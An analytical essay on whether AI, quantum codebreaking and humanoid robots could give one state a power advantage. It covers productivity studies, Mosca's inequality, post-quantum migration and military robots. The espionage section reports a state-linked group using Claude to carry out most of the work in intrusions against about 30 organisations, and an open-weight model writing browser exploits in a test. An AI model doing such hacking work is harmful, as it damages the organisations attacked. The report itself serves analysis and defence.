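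In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI tools from written code to released software and its use. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The full set of AI tools raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but people's total use of new apps did not increase.

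The two studies are consistent. Pull requests come in the middle of the chain, where Demirer and colleagues also found output more than doubling, and most of the gain disappears after that point. They explain the loss by how poorly AI's output substitutes for human effort. Their estimated elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human work. If the two inputs have equal weight, output at one stage is

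(½a⁻³ + ½h⁻³)^(−1/3)

where a is the amount of AI-assisted work coming in and h is the human effort applied to it, both starting at 1. Doubling a raises output by 21%. Even unlimited a raises it by only 26%, because people still have to check and finish the work. The equal weights are only an illustration, and the limit would rise if AI took over reviewing and releasing software as well. The data also exclude software that companies write for internal use, where some of the gains may be hiding.

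National statistics show even less of an effect. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) conclude that AI has had small effects on aggregate productivity and jobs. American productivity growth has picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June, before the strongest current models came out.

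Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, instead measures the extra demand from building data centres. The United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or 2.5% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the boom has raised GDP by only 0.3%, because imports absorb about three quarters of the extra spending. Much of the benefit therefore goes to the countries that make the equipment. Including the rise in share prices brings the estimated effect to 0.6%. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, and Furman calls the signs of those gains "debatable and not large".

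A lead of a few months matters little while gains arrive this slowly. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth, a rival that gets every model six months late but adopts it equally well would be about 0.75% poorer as a result. If the rival instead got the models at the same time but adopted them so poorly that it gained only half as much, it would fall about 14% behind over 20 years, which could shift the balance of power. The calculation would change if AI made growth explosive, but no such acceleration has appeared in the data.

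### AI in espionage and war

Hackers don't need factories or customers, so D is much shorter for them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group could use an American model until Anthropic noticed and banned its accounts, so it did not need a Chinese model as good as Claude. A government therefore does not fully control a lead held by a company that sells access worldwide.

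Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that, by mid-August 2026, suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in one Asian country. The claim is second-hand, and Booz Allen sells cyber services to the American government. There is good evidence that states are using AI to hack, but little public evidence of how much valuable information they have gained.

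Defenders can use the same lead. In July, AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. It describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have comparable models without safeguards. Chinese models can also be cheaper to run. An attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

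Many organisations take longer than that to update their systems. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep hostile actors from getting such abilities. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, recounts that by October so many critical flaws were being found that some people called the month "Black October". He thinks the strain on emergency teams is partly a sign that the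 system is working, since more people are now fixing flaws. The country that repairs its networks fastest may gain the most, and that speed depends more on administration than on having the best model.

Armies use AI on the battlefield mainly to process information and guide weapons. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, confirmed that American forces were using AI tools to sort through data in the war with Iran, and said that people made the final decisions on what to strike. The United States already had far stronger air power than Iran, so the campaign is weak evidence of how much AI would matter between evenly matched forces.

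In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot just before impact, so both sides have added software that lets the drone follow its target unaided. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported that this software raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Russia uses similar software, and both armies also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which nobody can jam. AI made individual weapons several times more effective within months, but the front line still moved slowly because the other side adapted almost as quickly.

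### The Mosca inequality

Quantum codebreaking is unusual because the countermeasure, post-quantum cryptography, is ready before the quantum computers it defends against. It only helps if people install it in time. An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a suitable machine exists, a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later". Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, therefore urges organisations with long-lived secrets to switch especially early.

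Under Mosca's rule, some of an organisation's data will be at risk if x + y > z, where x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to replace its encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption.

If a ministry's messages must stay secret for ten years, its migration takes five years, and a codebreaking machine is 12 years away, some of its messages will be at risk. A message sent today is safe because it will no longer be sensitive when the machine arrives. But a message sent in year four must stay secret until year 14, and an attacker who recorded it could read it in year 12. The messages at risk are those sent from year two to the end of the migration in year five, a period of x + y − z = 10 + 5 − 12 = 3 years. If the ministry could migrate in two years, no messages would be at risk.

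If the machine is only eight years away, messages the ministry sent in the past two years are also at risk, and no migration can protect them. This happens whenever x is greater than z.

For most digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, only y and z matter, because recording a signature today does not let anyone forge a login in the past. But a forged signature could let an attacker install malicious software or impersonate a bank, and organisations often find signatures harder to replace because they are built into so many devices.

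### How far the migration has got

Cloudflare, an American company that carries a large share of the world's web traffic, publishes the best running data on the migration to post-quantum encryption. In 2022 it switched on this encryption for all the websites it serves. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (Cloudflare, 2025) reports that most human traffic was encrypted this way by the end of October 2025. The share passed 65% in April 2026, according to *Cloudflare targets 2029 for full post-quantum security* (Cloudflare, 2026).

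These figures cover the easiest part of the switch to post-quantum encryption. According to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-Quantum Encryption Worldwide*, a connection counts once both the browser and Cloudflare support the new method, so a few browser makers could protect hundreds of millions of people with an automatic update. The figures exclude the link between Cloudflare and a website's own server, which Cloudflare tracks separately. They also exclude digital signatures and most of the equipment inside banks, power stations and armed forces.

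Cloudflare's experience shows how large y can be. It began preparing in 2019 and as of April planned to finish in 2029, ten years later. On 3 December it brought the date forward by two years because AI is speeding up research (Cloudflare, 2026, *Cloudflare will be fully post-quantum in 2027*). An ordinary bank or ministry has fewer cryptographers and more old equipment, although it can now buy finished products that did not exist in 2019.

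Government deadlines are later. In 2024 the American standards agency NIST proposed discouraging RSA-2048 after 2030 and disallowing all RSA and elliptic-curve encryption and signatures in its standards after 2035. An executive order has since set a 2030 deadline for migration, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. Neither deadline would protect messages that spies have already recorded, but if a codebreaking machine appears in the mid-2030s, the earlier one would protect nearly all new messages, while the later one could leave the slowest organisations exposed.

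### A secret machine and a known one

Old messages can still be worth decrypting. Starting in 1943, American codebreakers worked on Soviet telegrams sent during the 1940s, in a project later called Venona. The Soviets had reused some encryption keys that were meant to be used only once. Years after the telegrams were sent, the decrypted texts helped identify Klaus Fuchs, who had passed on atomic secrets, and the British diplomat Donald Maclean. The Soviet Union learned of the project from its own spies in the late 1940s, but it could not take back the telegrams the Americans already had.

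A secret quantum computer would be most useful for this kind of silent reading. Forging a signature or stealing cryptocurrency would bring quicker rewards, but victims might notice and work out how the attacker did it. The owner would also have to limit how often it acted on what it read, as Britain did with its wartime codebreaking.

Once a rival knew that someone had a quantum computer able to break current encryption, every important institution would hurry to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, and the computer's owner would lose access to most new messages. Secrecy would be worth much less if the main targets had already switched. If they finish by 2030 and the computer arrives in 2036, its owner will be able to read only those of their messages that are at least six years old. An owner who makes the computer public can sell computing time and use it openly for chemistry. Companies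 want customers and investors to know about their progress, so a government that wanted secrecy would probably have to take control of a project before it succeeded.

Speed limits the usefulness of both IonQ's and Google's quantum computer designs. A spy agency with a machine as slow as IonQ's would have to choose carefully which of millions of recorded conversations to decrypt. A machine as fast as Google's would be far more valuable, but the main benefit would probably still be better intelligence about slow-moving institutions. That could win a negotiation or expose a network of agents, but it falls well short of a lasting shift in power.

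### The lattice results of November 2026

Most of the new encryption relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given position is easy in two dimensions but appears to be extremely hard in hundreds, even for a quantum computer. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of lattice results that one of its Claude models had found. Three supported the security of certain lattice systems. The fourth described a quantum algorithm that solves some specially structured lattice problems much faster than earlier methods.

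This does not put current data at risk. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) explains that the attacks would need quantum computers that don't exist, and even then would take longer than the life of the galaxy. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group, similarly found that the new algorithm does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American standards for post-quantum encryption and signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advises organisations to keep migrating. On 3 December NIST said it remained confident in its standards.

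In the same week, American officials urged a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography for a separate reason. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), by the news site The Record, reports that unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use prompted this. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but outsiders can't tell how serious the discoveries are without details.

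Both events affect the z in Mosca's rule, which people usually treat as the wait for a quantum computer. A mathematical discovery could break an encryption method sooner, perhaps on ordinary computers. AI makes such discoveries more likely, and a new algorithm can spread in an afternoon, while a quantum computer takes years to copy. A state that found such an algorithm first could gain a real advantage but easily lose it, because anyone with a similar AI model might find the algorithm too.

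Organisations can reduce the risk by combining methods. The connections Cloudflare counts use both an elliptic-curve method and the lattice-based ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both. A flaw in ML-KEM alone would leave today's messages as safe as they were before the switch, at least until someone builds a large quantum computer. Organisations that can change their encryption with a software update will also recover from a newly discovered flaw much faster than those that must replace hardware.

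### Humanoids in armies and factories

Armed forces have barely begun to test humanoids. In February 2026 the American start-up Foundation sent two of its Phantom robots to Ukraine for trials, according to *Time* magazine. In China, the robot maker UBTech won a contract worth about $37 million in late 2025 to test humanoids at border crossings in Guangxi, where their jobs include guiding travellers. Neither trial has produced public evidence that a humanoid does a military job better than a cheaper machine.

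Drones and simpler ground robots are far ahead of humanoids in military use. Ukraine said it made more than two million drones in 2024. Its wheeled and tracked robots carry ammunition to the front, lay mines and bring back wounded soldiers. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with only drones and ground robots. A tracked robot suits this work better than a humanoid because it is lower, more stable and cheap enough to lose, and most of these jobs don't require a humanoid's expensive hands.

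Humanoid robots might eventually be useful inside buildings, ships and vehicles designed for people, where they could climb ladders, open hatches and use existing equipment. But an army would need robots that work for days in mud and cold and under jamming, and companies are still struggling to make them reliable in clean factories. An opponent could also copy captured robots or destroy them with drones that cost far less.

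Labour is the more plausible route to national power. Goldman Sachs's forecasts imply that roughly 19 million humanoids would be shipped between 2026 and 2035. If half of them worked in China and each did as much as one person, they would add about 1.3% to a workforce of more than 700 million. By a common rule of thumb, output rises by about 0.6% for each 1% of extra labour, so China's economy would be 0.8% larger. Chinese officials expected the country's working-age population to shrink by 35 million between 2021 and 2025, and the robots would make up for less than a third of that loss.

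The effect could become important in the 2040s if shipments kept growing and the robots worked two or three shifts a day. It would help ageing countries most, including China, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe. The balance of power would shift only if one country also used the robots much more than its rivals, but makers have good reason to export them. China could instead restrict exports of parts. When it limited sales of rare-earth magnets in 2025, Elon Musk said the shortage affected Optimus. Such restrictions might delay a rival for a few years while it built its own supply, but conventional robots could fill part of the gap.

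### Dates, countermeasures and evidence

The dates below are rough judgements based on the forecasts for each technology and the delays described above. "Advantage" here means a clear, though possibly temporary, benefit for one major state over another.

| Technology and use | Earliest serious date | Central estimate | Who could copy or counter it | How firm the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
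| Present-day AI in espionage and war | Already, on a small scale | 2027 to 2029 | Rivals whose models are three to seven months behind; defenders who fix flaws quickly | Fairly firm that states use it, weak on how much they gain |
| AI in the wider economy | About 2030 | Late 2030s | Any country that adopts AI equally well, including with open-weight models | Firm on small effects so far, weak on later dates |
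| Superintelligence | 2028 | Mid-2030s, with a very wide range | Rivals a few months behind, through their own systems, theft or sabotage | Weak; nobody has built one |
| Quantum codebreaking | About 2030 | Late 2030s | Few states could copy the machine quickly, but anyone can migrate to new encryption | Fairly firm on the defence, moderate on the hardware, very weak on secret projects |
| Humanoid robots as labour | Mid-2030s | 2040s | Countries that buy or build similar robots, or automate in other ways | Weak; few robots do paid work |
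| Humanoid robots in combat | Late 2030s | No useful estimate | Any army with cheap drones | Very weak; only small trials |
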